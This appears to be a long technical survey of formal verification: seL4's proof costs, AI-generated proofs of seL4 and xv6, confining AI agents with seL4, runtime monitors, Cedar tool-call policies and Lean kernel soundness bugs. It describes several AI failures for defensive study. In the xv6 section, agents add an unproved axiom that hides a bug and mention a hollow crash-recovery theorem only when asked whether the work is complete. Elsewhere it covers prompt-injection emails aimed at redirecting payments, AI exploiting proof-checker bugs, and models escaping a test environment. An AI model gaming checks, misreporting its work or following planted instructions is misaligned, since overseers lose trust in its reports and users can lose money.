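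| Change | Work on the kernel | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisation with no visible effect | Varied | Low, roughly in proportion to the size of the change |
| New call that runs a short, fixed sequence of existing calls | 1 day | Under 1 person-week |
| Interrupts, Arm page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

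Reply capabilities let a server answer the program that called it. The kernel creates one when a message arrives and deletes it as soon as the server has used it. The existing proof relied on the kernel creating and deleting capabilities only under controlled conditions. The team now had to prove that those conditions held on many new paths through the code. Some did not, so the team had to write special-case proofs or change invariants, and then prove each changed invariant again for the whole kernel.

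The number of existing invariants that a change disturbs therefore predicts the effort of re-proving the code better than the number of lines changed. For example, the change to object creation described earlier took nine person-months to re-prove because it broke an invariant about alignment. A designer who expects to need a feature that would disturb invariants if added later should include it before the proof starts.

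Verification also removes a common maintenance task, fixing implementation bugs in the verified code, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

### Features that wait for their proofs

Developers can usually write a feature much faster than they can verify it. The largest example in seL4 is the MCS configuration, which supports mixed-criticality systems. In these systems, critical and less critical programs share a processor, as a car's braking and entertainment software might, and the kernel must stop either from using up the other's time.

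MCS changes the kernel's code and its interface in many places. Proofcraft completed the functional correctness proof for MCS on RISC-V in June 2026 and describes the milestone as "years in the making". Until then, users had to choose between MCS and a verified kernel. Users of 64-bit Arm processors still face this choice, although Proofcraft is now adapting the proof for them. The RISC-V proof covers functional correctness but not integrity or confidentiality.

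Proofs for new processors arrive in stages too. On 64-bit Arm, Proofcraft announced the proof of functional correctness in April 2024, integrity in April 2025 and confidentiality in August 2026. A customer who needed confidentiality had to wait 28 months longer than one who needed only functional correctness.

Much of this work depends on government money. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the confidentiality proof, the US defence research agency DARPA is funding the Arm version of MCS, and a German agency is funding the multikernel. A company that needs another feature verified may have to pay for the proof or find a sponsor.

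Smaller changes need not be delayed. For example, Proofcraft delivered the new interface for loading domain schedules together with its proof. Supporting new boards also takes much less work than it used to. In a 2025 seL4 Summit abstract, Gerwin Klein reports that the share of Arm platforms with a verified seL4 rose from 13% to 90% in a year, and that the proofs held for one new platform without any work by proof engineers.

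### Testing AI on seL4's theorems

Most of seL4's budget went into proofs, so AI that writes proofs could change these figures greatly. Several groups have tested language models on theorems the seL4 team had already proved by hand.

*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoReal-Prover, a small model trained to write a whole proof in one attempt. Given each theorem with the relevant definitions and lemmas, it proved 341 of 660 theorems, or 51.67%. The best earlier result was 27.06%, on a different set of 340 theorems.

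He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, built proofs one step at a time:

1. A small language model looks at the current state of the proof and suggests 128 possible next steps.
2. Isabelle tries each one. A program repairs some of the rejected steps, for instance by replacing the name of a lemma that does not exist with a similar name that does.
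3. Other tools discard any state that repeats another or that has a counterexample.
4. The search continues from the most promising states. If it fails, Isabelle's automatic prover, Sledgehammer, tries to finish the job.

This method proved 2,167 theorems, or 77.6% of those tested, while Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%. But it proved only about 20% of the 393 theorems whose human proofs had more than ten lines.

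Percentages from different test sets are hard to compare. He and colleagues also tried Selene, which produced the earlier 27.06% result, and it proved only 5.6% of their theorems.

They estimate that their method would save experts 71.1% of the effort of writing proofs. They gave the system the opening lines of each human proof and measured how many it needed before it could finish the rest. No engineers took part. The estimate also excludes the hardest part of the original work, in which the seL4 team had to discover more than 150 invariants before they had theorems to prove. In these tests, the system started with a true theorem and a library of useful lemmas.

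General-purpose coding agents have since done better than these small specialised models. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave an agent whole lemmas in Rocq (formerly Coq) and let it choose its own approach. The agent proved every lemma they tried, including all 318 in the reglang library, where earlier systems based on language models had proved barely one in eight.

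In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou used a coding agent to verify one stage of a compiler without writing any of the proof by hand. Human experts had needed several months to verify a closely related stage, but the agent had their proof as a template, so its task was easier.

### Verifying xv6 with AI agents

The xv6 proof is a much harder test, because no earlier proof of the kernel existed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to work out the theorem, the invariants, the specification of every function and the proofs. The two of them took 102 days, or less than seven person-months. At seL4's rate of half a person-day per line, a kernel of this size would have taken about 15 person-years.

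| | seL4 in 2009 | xv6 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| All lines of proof | About 200,000 | 1,597,440 |
| Lines of proof per line of code | 23 | 240 |
| The same, without general tools and libraries | 19 | 109 |
| Lowest level covered | C code | Compiled machine code |
| Every kernel call finishes | Proved | Not proved |
| Confidentiality | Proved in 2013 | Not proved |

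For xv6, the figure of 109 also leaves out proofs about user programs and files that tools generated automatically.

The ratios are not strictly comparable, because the xv6 proof covers machine code. For example, the compiler replaced a division by 360 with a shift and a multiplication by a 64-bit constant, and the proof had to show that this gives the same answer. The agents also often spelled out small steps that human experts would leave to automatic tools, because this made the proof faster to check. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich later asked an agent to translate everything into Lean, the result was about half as long.

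A proof's length matters less when nobody has to write or read it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions, and they also paid for cloud computers. A 24-core machine takes 81 minutes to check the whole development.

The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in the text-search program grep. Most of the kernel bugs were found because a proof failed, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed one because the specification they had to write for the kill call looked so strange. A request to kill process number 0, which does not exist, marked an unused process record as killed, so some later program would die as soon as it started. This bug broke none of the kernel's invariants.

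Kaashoek and Zeldovich also had to guide the agents closely, typing about 160,000 words of instructions. The agents were good at proving a function once it had a clear specification, but bad at inventing the concepts that keep specifications short. In the file system, the agents described every operation in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks until the researchers made them define files and directories. Several times, an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting any closer to a proof.

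Some mistakes were more dangerous. One agent changed the kernel's code and added an unproved axiom, which hid a bug the agent had not noticed. Another proved a theorem about recovery after a power failure, and Rocq accepted the proof. But the theorem assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it guaranteed nothing about real crashes. The agent had recorded this problem in a long design document, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich learned of it only when they asked whether the work was complete.

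### Whether designers still need the restrictions

These results could mean that designing for verification has become optional. Xv6 was not designed for it, yet Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little apart from fixing bugs. For example, they removed a debugging command that ignored locks and made the kernel correctly handle running out of process numbers.

Where the code was awkward to verify, the verifiers usually adapted the proof. For example, the kernel halts if it tries to load a program over a reserved page at the top of the address space, and the code has no check to prevent this. The verifiers proved that it cannot happen, because the computer would run out of physical memory before the program reached that page. Someone designing for verification would probably have added a check.

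The main purpose of some restrictions, such as seL4's ban on pointers to local variables, was to save human effort on proofs. A team starting today with capable AI agents would need another reason to adopt those restrictions.

The result is weaker evidence about size, because xv6 is a teaching kernel and was already small and simple. A proof of 6,657 lines does not show that agents could verify a system with millions of lines.

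The other reading is that restrictions still make proofs easier to maintain, specifications easier to read and stronger properties easier to prove. Maintenance is now the weakest of these reasons. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof 26 times for new versions of xv6, and the 25 updates they could measure took a median of 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours, after a new check in the C code changed a specification. By comparison, adding one simple system call to seL4 had taken its team up to a week of human work.

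However, these updates were mostly small, and none was comparable to adding reply capabilities. Changing existing specifications and invariants was the slowest part of the xv6 project, because each change affected many files. So maintenance takes much less work with AI, but changes that affect the whole kernel still take the most.

Specifications are a better reason to keep a design simple, since people still have to read them, and a smaller, more regular interface makes them shorter. The main xv6 theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, not counting the official description of the processor, which adds 21,212. About 3,000 of the 4,627 lines describe memory and devices, and other projects could reuse them. Most of the rest define what may appear on the screen when a user types certain commands, such as echo and cat. A theorem about more commands would need a longer statement, and a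 mistake in that statement could make the theorem useless.

Restricted languages can also work well with AI. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes an AI agent that wrote 77,700 lines of SPARK, for which GNATprove proved 49,280 conditions. Human supervision cost an estimated 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand. The proofs still missed several critical defects, so people had to look for problems that the contracts did not cover.

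The best reason for restrictions is that stronger properties may be false without them, and no prover can prove something false. The xv6 kernel halts if it runs out of space for its in-memory records of files, so a program that uses enough files could stop the whole machine. The main theorem permits this because it never requires the system to produce any output. Proving that every program keeps making progress would require changing the kernel.

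A proof of noninterference would also fail for xv6, because its programs share one pool of memory and a failed request can reveal that other programs have used it up. On seL4, each program can use only the memory it has authority over, and a fixed schedule stops one domain from affecting when another runs. Designers who need isolation this strong would have to adopt restrictions like these even if the proofs took no effort.

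## Confining AI components with a verified kernel

Nobody can prove that a large AI model is functionally correct, because nobody has a precise specification of everything it should do. A designer can leave the model unverified and use a verified kernel to limit what the program acting on the model's outputs can access. The kernel enforces those limits even if the model makes a mistake or an attacker manipulates it.

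AI agents are programs that let a model act through tools such as email or a bank account. Developers often run them in containers, which separate programs but share one operating-system kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns that a single flaw in that kernel could let an agent escape. It recommends gVisor, which handles a container's system calls in a separate program, or Kata Containers, which gives each workload a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Neither has a proof like seL4's. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) examined current agents and found no deliberate isolation between their tools, so there is often no separation inside the container either.

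### The HACMS helicopter

The closest test of this design outside AI was DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Between 2012 and 2017, it rebuilt software for several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Professional attackers tested the vehicles before and after the rebuild. They compromised the original helicopter within an hour, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018).

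The helicopter has a flight computer, which controls the flying, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, give a simplified account of how engineers rebuilt the mission computer:

1. They put all the existing software, including Linux, into one virtual machine on seL4. This added no security by itself.
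2. They divided the software among several virtual machines, with narrow channels between them.
3. They replaced the critical parts, such as encryption and communication with the ground, with small programs that run directly on seL4. They wrote these in Ivory, a restricted language without heap allocation, pointer arithmetic or null pointers.
4. They left the camera software in its own Linux virtual machine and assumed that an attacker could take it over.

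The helicopter's flight computer still ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system with no formal proof of correctness. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because the mission computer separated it from the outside world.

The attackers had six weeks and full access to the design documents, source code and compiled programs. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that they also had administrator access to the Linux virtual machine, so they could run any code there. They could wreck the camera software, but they could not get out of the virtual machine or disrupt the flight. In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission in Arizona with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB device attacked it. It completed its course without the pilot touching the controls.

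DARPA's *HACMS* overstates the result when it says the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain stuck. The camera's Linux needed the version of seL4 that supports virtual machines, for which Klein and colleagues list a proof of functional correctness but not of integrity or confidentiality. They also describe the link between the kernel's proofs and the security of the whole vehicle as informal. The attack test is useful evidence about these gaps, but it covers only the attacks one team tried.

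The attackers did find other weaknesses. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the final report of the group that led the attackers, says that one aircraft could still leave its geofence, the boundary it was supposed to stay inside. A ground vehicle could be driven into obstacles because its software poorly modeled how quickly it could slow down. Draper attributes both problems to specifications that did not match what people wanted. The attackers found no failure of isolation in the verified components.

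An attacker who controlled the camera could also send false data to the mission software, so that software had to check whatever it received. Checking only the format of messages does not catch false data in a well-formed message. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that the message checks in the HACMS autopilot protected it only against malformed messages. The problem is worse for AI agents because, unlike a camera that only has to send images, they often have to spend money or change records to be useful.

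### One protection domain for each agent and tool

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, November 2026) describes a prototype that applies the same idea to teams of AI agents. Alhindi built it with Microkit, a tool for making seL4 systems whose structure never changes while they run. Every agent and every tool has its own protection domain, Microkit's basic unit, which is a single program with its own memory and capabilities.

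The language model itself runs elsewhere. Each agent's protection domain contains a short program that sends the conversation to the model and carries out the model's replies. The agent can call a tool only through a channel, and a tool with several functions can have a separate channel for each. The bank tool has four functions: showing its status, adding a payee, approving a payment and making a payment. A payment goes through as follows:

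1. The model replies that the agent should pay an invoice.
2. The agent's program calls the channel for making payments.
3. The kernel checks whether this protection domain has a capability for that channel. If not, it refuses the call.
4. If so, the kernel switches to the bank tool and gives it the caller's badge, a number attached to the capability when the system was built.
5. The bank tool looks up the badge in a table to identify the agent and the function, then records the payment under that agent's name.

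The agent cannot change its badge, so a hijacked agent cannot approve a payment in another agent's name.

Agents pass work to one another through shared memory, because a direct call could block the caller for minutes. Each pair of agents that may work together has two memory regions, and each agent can write to only one of them. Each agent has its own budget of processor time, and a tool runs on the budget of the agent that calls it, so an agent that floods a tool with requests uses up only its own time. A supervisor can stop one agent while the others continue.

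A file called the system description lists every protection domain, channel and shared memory region. Alhindi's software generates it from a shorter policy file that defines which tools and other agents each agent may use. Microkit turns the description into a list of every kernel object and capability in the system, and a program creates exactly those at startup. Because the structure is fixed, a designer can analyse all the agents' permissions before running the system.

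### A team that fails a rule each agent passes

Alhindi's main example is an accounts-payable team, with five agents and five tools, that pays a small firm's suppliers. Including the supervisor, drivers and network software, the system has 22 protection domains and 43 channels.

Alhindi checks the team against the Rule of Two, a Meta guideline for limiting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. Under this rule, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things: read untrusted text, access private data, and change something or send information out.

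| Agent | Untrusted text it reads directly | Private data | What it can change | How email text can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Inbox | None | Nothing | Directly |
| Invoice | None | Firm's records | Ledger | From the email agent |
| Coordinator | None | Bank status | Payees, ledger, whether an agent keeps running | From the invoice agent |
| Approval | None | Firm's records | Approvals, ledger | Through notes in the ledger |
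| Payment | None | Bank status | Payments, ledger | Through notes in the ledger |

Every agent passes the rule on its own, since none has all three properties. But agents pass text to one another, so Alhindi's check also follows the paths that text can take. Let R(U) be the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, R(P) the set that private data can reach, and C the set of agents that can change something. The team fails if any agent belongs to all three sets:

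R(U) ∩ R(P) ∩ C ≠ ∅

Here the invoice, coordinator, approval and payment agents all do. For example, a supplier's email could pass through the email and invoice agents to the coordinator, which can change the bank's list of payees.

The team needs only four items from each invoice: its number, the order number, the total and the supplier. Alhindi's repair therefore replaces the email agent with a parser, a small program that doesn't use a model. The parser extracts these items and discards everything else. With this change, the team passes the check.

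To test the analysis, Alhindi put a malicious email in the inbox. It contained a genuine invoice and a note telling AI assistants to change the supplier's bank account. Each version of the team ran 40 times:

| Outcome | Original team | Team with the parser |
|---|---|---|
| The note reached the coordinator | 23 runs | 0 runs |
| The coordinator changed a supplier's account | 7 runs | 0 runs |
| The attacker received a payment | 0 runs | 0 runs |

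The original team lost no money because it had approved the invoices with the old account details. The next payment to that supplier would have gone to the new account.

The parser is now part of the trusted computing base. The check relies on the parser's output being safe, so it would not detect a parser bug that let a sender's instructions through in the supplier field. DARPA says that HACMS formally verified its parsers, and a parser this small would be a good candidate for verification too. A parser cannot help a team that needs the full text, for instance to summarise a customer's complaint. Then the designer has to keep either private data or the power to act away from every agent the text can reach.

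### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives an agent tasks in a simulated world and hides an attacker's instructions in the data the agent reads. Alhindi used the banking and Slack (workplace chat) parts, which contain 249 attack cases and 37 tasks without attacks, and ran each three times. The agent ran on seL4, while the simulated tools ran outside it.

The agent could call every function in one arrangement, while in the other it had capabilities only for the functions its task needed. The model received the same list of functions both times, so any calls outside its permissions went to the kernel.

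| | Every function allowed | Only the task's functions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 48% | 7% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |

The reduction in successful attacks came from the permissions. Under attack, the model attempted 2,095 calls to functions it was not allowed to use, and the kernel refused them all. Moving the agent to seL4 alone made little difference, since 52% of attacks succeeded without seL4.

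Alhindi reports no statistically significant drop in completed tasks. But with only 37 tasks, the test could easily miss a real drop, and a fall from 68% to 58% would matter to users. Some tasks failed because the model tried to call a function it did not need and the kernel refused. Showing the model only the functions it is allowed to use might prevent some of these failures.

The 7% figure also depends on the model, which sometimes ignored the hidden instructions or failed to carry them out. Alhindi therefore replaced the model with a hostile script that made every call that an attack required. With every function allowed, the script succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases. With restricted permissions, the kernel blocked 181 of those attacks (73%) and the other 67 (27%) succeeded. A designer who wants limits that do not depend on the model's behaviour should plan around 27% rather than 7%.

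Even 27% may be too low for real systems. Alhindi took each task's permissions from the benchmark's own reference solution, so the agent had almost exactly the permissions it needed. Someone setting them before knowing the task would probably have to allow more. The experiments also used only two of AgentDojo's four parts and one small 2024 model, GPT-4o mini. A newer model might follow hidden instructions less often, or carry them out more competently when it does. The result for the hostile script does not depend on the model.

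### Why a payment to the wrong person still passes

Every attack that succeeded under the restricted permissions used only functions that the user's task required. About half of the successful attacks on the model used the function for sending money.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a €50 bill, and hidden text in the bill gives the attacker's account number. The correct call and the fraudulent one are:

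```
send_money(supplier, 50)
send_money(attacker, 50)
```

The agent needs a capability for send_money to do its job. The kernel checks that capability and delivers the message, but the recipient is data inside the message, which the kernel does not interpret. Neither call violates seL4's integrity theorem, because the agent has authority to make both.

A designer could set finer limits by creating a separate payment function for each approved supplier, so that the agent could pay only the suppliers whose functions it holds. But some part of the system must be able to add new suppliers, and the malicious email in the accounts-payable test targeted that ability. Without separate functions, a trusted program has to check the recipient before the bank tool acts.

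Requiring one agent to approve a payment and another to make it helps if an attacker takes over only one of them. But the same model directs both agents, so the model could have one approve a fraudulent payment and the other pay it.

### What the proofs do not cover in the prototype

No seL4 proof covers the system that Alhindi ran. It was a debug build on an emulated 64-bit Arm computer, and its time budgets rely on the MCS configuration, whose proof for that processor is still in progress.

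The software that sets up the capabilities is also unverified. If it gave the payment channel to the wrong agent, an analysis of the system description would not reveal the mistake. Klein and colleagues made more progress on this problem with CAmkES, an older tool for building seL4 systems. It automatically generated proofs that the low-level list of capabilities matched the designer's description. The researchers also proved that a precise model of the startup program was correct, but did not verify its code. Similar work on Microkit is under way.

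Another gap is the relay, a program outside seL4 that passes messages between the agents and the model. It holds the password for the model's service and can read every conversation. It cannot call tools, but an attacker who controlled it could forge the model's replies to every agent and so direct the whole team. The emulator, not seL4, restricts the agents' network access. Alhindi cites an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in a proxy, the environment's only permitted connection to the outside. A verified kernel would not have fixed that flaw, but it could have limited what the proxy could reach.

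Running the model on the same machine would remove the need to send conversations to an outside service. But large models normally run on graphics processors, which use direct memory access, so the kernel's proof would apply only if their drivers were verified too.

Alhindi did not measure speed, because timings from an emulator would not reflect real hardware. Waiting for the model probably takes far longer than the kernel's checks. Development effort may be a bigger obstacle, since most agent software is written for an environment like Linux and cannot run directly in a protection domain. Developers could put it in a Linux virtual machine, as HACMS did with the camera software, and keep each tool in its own protection domain. The kernel would still control every tool call, but it could not separate agents that shared the virtual machine.

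### Other autonomous systems on seL4

Alhindi knows of no earlier system that runs teams of language-model agents on seL4. Other current projects use the kernel mainly for robots and vehicles. The 2026 seL4 Summit abstracts include ARSENAL, which is porting the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of robotics software, to seL4 for US Army ground vehicles. Its developers have working prototypes of two versions, one with a reduced Linux and one running directly on seL4. INSPECTA, a DARPA-funded project led by Collins Aerospace, is applying its seL4 development tools to several autonomous platforms. The car maker NIO presented SkyOS, its system software for vehicles.

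Like HACMS, these projects use seL4 to keep a fault in one component from spreading to others. Their structure is mostly known in advance, whereas some AI agents create further agents while they work. seL4 allows this because a program can create new components and pass capabilities to them, but a designer could no longer check the full set of agents before the system starts. Guangtao Zhu at UNSW Sydney is developing Carrels, a prototype that can create, move and remove isolated applications on seL4 while the system runs. It targets small server programs, but agents that start other agents would need the same ability.

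## Checking an AI system's outputs with a small verified program

The seL4 kernel controls which functions an agent may call, but Alhindi notes that it cannot check whether a particular call is right. Another small program can check each AI proposal and accept it, refuse it or substitute a safer action. The AI stays unverified, while only this checking program needs a proof.

Like proof-carrying code, this approach works best when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

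### Runtime monitors with a fallback controller

When a vehicle's AI has a command refused, something still has to steer. The Simplex architecture pairs the AI with a simple fallback controller and a monitor that decides which of them is in control. *GURU* (2026) credits the design to a 2001 paper by Sha. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback doesn't have to do the AI's whole job. For example, the fallback for an AI that drives across a city only needs to stop the car.

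Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The monitor checks the gap every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes slow the car by 5 m/s². If the monitor lets the AI drive until the next check and then brakes, the car needs:

```
distance before the next check:  20 × 0.1        =  2 m
braking distance:                20² / (2 × 5)   = 40 m
total:                                             42 m
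```

The monitor lets the AI continue if the gap is at least 42 m and brakes otherwise. At three successive checks the gap is 45 m, 43 m and 41 m, so the monitor brakes at the third. The car stops after another 40 m, with 1 m to spare.

The proof uses the invariant that the gap is at least 40 m at every check before braking starts. If the gap is 42 m or more, the AI uses up 2 m before the next check, which leaves at least 40 m. If the gap is less than 42 m, the monitor brakes while there is still room to stop. The proof holds however the AI chooses its commands, as long as it does not speed up.

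Because of that exception, the monitor has to allow for the worst command the AI could give. If the AI can accelerate at 3 m/s², the car could reach 20.3 m/s by the next check, having covered 2.015 m, and would then need 41.209 m to stop. The total is about 43.2 m, so a gap of 43 m would pass the 42 m rule and end in a collision.

The proof also assumes that the brakes and sensors work as described. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 4 m/s², a car that starts braking at 41 m hits the obstacle at about 8.5 m/s. If the sensor can overestimate the gap by 3 m, the original 42 m limit must rise to 45 m. No margin helps if the sensor misses the obstacle altogether. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the same design to perception, the step that turns sensor data into a model of the surroundings.

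US F-16 fighters carry a system of this kind called Auto GCAS, which takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), its fallback is a predefined manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. Auto GCAS shows that the architecture works in service, but it provides little evidence about supervising an AI, because the untrusted controller is usually a human pilot. Its fallback is also unusually easy, since climbing nearly always avoids the ground. By contrast, a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash, and an agent that abandons a set of database changes halfway may leave the records inconsistent.

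Some designs don't need a fallback that has been proved safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes one that replaces that proof with checks while the system runs. Broadly, the system keeps the last plan that passed a safety check and follows it if the next plan fails. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. The checks still need an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

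### Cedar's rules for tool calls

Software agents mostly act by calling tools, so a checking program can sit between the agent and its tools. Cedar is a language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed for rules about who may do what. The following policy would let an agent pay two suppliers up to €500 at a time:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"SendMoney", resource)
when {
  ["supplier_17", "supplier_23"].contains(context.input.recipient) &&
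  context.input.amount <= 500
};
```

Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does, so it allows a payment of €50 to supplier_17 but denies the same payment to an attacker's account. Cedar can stop the fraudulent payment that the seL4 kernel would deliver, unless the attacker can change the list of suppliers.

Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, explain how they limited the language so that tools could analyse its policies:

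- Policies have no general loops and cannot change anything, so evaluation always ends and the order of the policies does not matter.
- Policies can multiply a whole number only by a constant.
- Each policy refers to a limited set of users, groups and other objects, which a tool can work out from its text. The tool can then avoid formulas about every possible object, which might leave a solver without an answer.

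As a result, questions about Cedar policies translate into formulas from a decidable class. This is a stronger guarantee than GNATprove or the Linux verifier offers, since both sometimes reject correct programs.

An example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* shows why this is useful. A shop lets its agent discount orders of 50 items or more, except for limited editions. Someone then narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The extra condition looks like a tighter rule. To compare the versions, a solver looks for a request that the new policy allows and the old one refuses:

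```
quantity ≥ 50  and  limited edition  and  quantity ≤ 200
```

An order for 73 limited-edition items satisfies all three conditions, so the new policy is more permissive.

Cutler and colleagues used Lean to prove that Cedar follows its decision rule and that policies which pass its type checker do not cause type errors. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) also proves that any property the analysis reports as holding does hold for every request, and that any violation it reports is real. Both of these results assume that the SMT solver is correct. Building the model took 158 hours and proving it correct took 505. Updating it for each of three new language features took between a few minutes and eight days.

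These proofs cover a Lean model of Cedar. The checker that customers use is written in Rust and is not itself verified. AWS tests it against the verified model instead of proving that the two agree. By 2024, such tests had uncovered nearly two dozen bugs.

AWS has offered Cedar rules for AI agents as a finished product since March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway intercepts each tool call, checks it against the policies, and hides tools that the policies would always refuse from the agent. Some facts used in these checks, such as a customer's status, come from a login token that the model cannot alter. The rules do not cover calls that bypass the gateway.

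Cedar evaluates each request separately, so the policy above would allow ten payments of €500 in a row. AWS has since released Dogwood, an extension whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an easy mistake in writing such rules. Suppose an agent may transfer $5,000 in total and makes three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because the total is still zero at each check. A rule that adds up requests refuses the third, which would bring the total to $6,000.

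Formal analysis is well suited to finding that kind of mistake, but Cedar's analysis tools do not work on Dogwood's rules about history, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. Designers therefore have to choose between a rule they can analyse completely and one that can express a spending limit.

### False proofs that Lean accepted

Proof assistants are the clearest example of a small program checking an untrusted AI's output. An AI can write millions of lines of proof, and people rely on the result because it is accepted by Lean's kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs (unrelated to an operating system kernel). A soundness bug in the kernel lets it accept a false theorem. One such bug is enough to make every statement provable, since anything follows from a contradiction.

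In July 2026 people found two soundness bugs in Lean's kernel within a week. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean (2026) published a fix on 22 July. Only a program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, so people who checked untrusted proofs separately, as Lean recommends, were safe from it.

The other bug defeated that precaution. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, a famous open problem, says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The disproof was bogus, but Lean accepted it.

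skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes an explanation by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura. When the kernel processed certain nested data types, it dropped some of their parameters before checking them, so an invalid expression could hide there. Lean's normal front end would have caught the expression, but a program could send the definition straight to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July. The developers had a fix within an hour, and Lean (2026) released it the same day.

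The false proof also passed a slightly old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. It exploited both Lean's bug and a different bug in nanoda. Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week earlier, so an up-to-date version would have rejected the proof. A second checker therefore helps, but less than it would if mistakes in proofs were accidental.

Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, quotes de Moura's warning that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." Training makes this worse because a system rewarded whenever Lean accepts a proof is also rewarded for exploiting a bug. Bugs outside the kernel can be exploited too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) presented a bogus proof that relied on a flaw in Lean's function for extracting part of a string.

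### A checker proved consistent

Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers and verifying some of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command in Lean 4.35.0 that rechecks a project inside a sandbox. The command's strictest mode runs four kernels besides the official one.

One of them, con-leche, has a proof of consistency. The AI model Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The theorem says that for any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts, set theory contains a mathematical structure in which they are all true. No structure makes a contradiction true, so con-leche can never accept one. The proof did not make the program slower, and con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking Lean's main mathematical library.

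This is somewhat circular, since the official kernel checked con-leche's own proof. But the Collatz exploit worked only by bypassing Lean's front end, which an honest mistake in an ordinary proof would be unlikely to do. The theorem also assumes that set theory is consistent, which few mathematicians doubt.

Con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and supporting libraries. To guard against errors in these, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, refines con-leche's checking algorithm. A false proof that relied on compiler bugs would now have to exploit bugs in both the Lean and Rust compilers.

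*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) introduced another of the kernels. This kernel shared the Collatz bug because its treatment of the relevant data types closely follows the official code, which shows why independence matters. De Moura expects the kernel's verification to be complete within months.

None of these kernels would reject a correct proof of the wrong theorem, such as the one about power failures in the xv6 project.

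### Proposals to govern advanced AI by proof

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want to extend this approach to the most capable AI systems. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they propose that people run powerful AI only if it provably meets human requirements, and only on hardware that enforces this. They argue that AI will make the proofs practical to produce and that even a superintelligent system cannot do what is mathematically impossible.

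The last point is true of theorems, but people rely on the programs and machines that check them. A system trying to escape would not need to prove something false if it could find a bug like the one in July. Con-leche is a good solution for the checker, but deciding what the theorem should be about is harder.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides that problem into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out. In the braking example, the equations of motion are the world model and "never hit the obstacle" is the specification.

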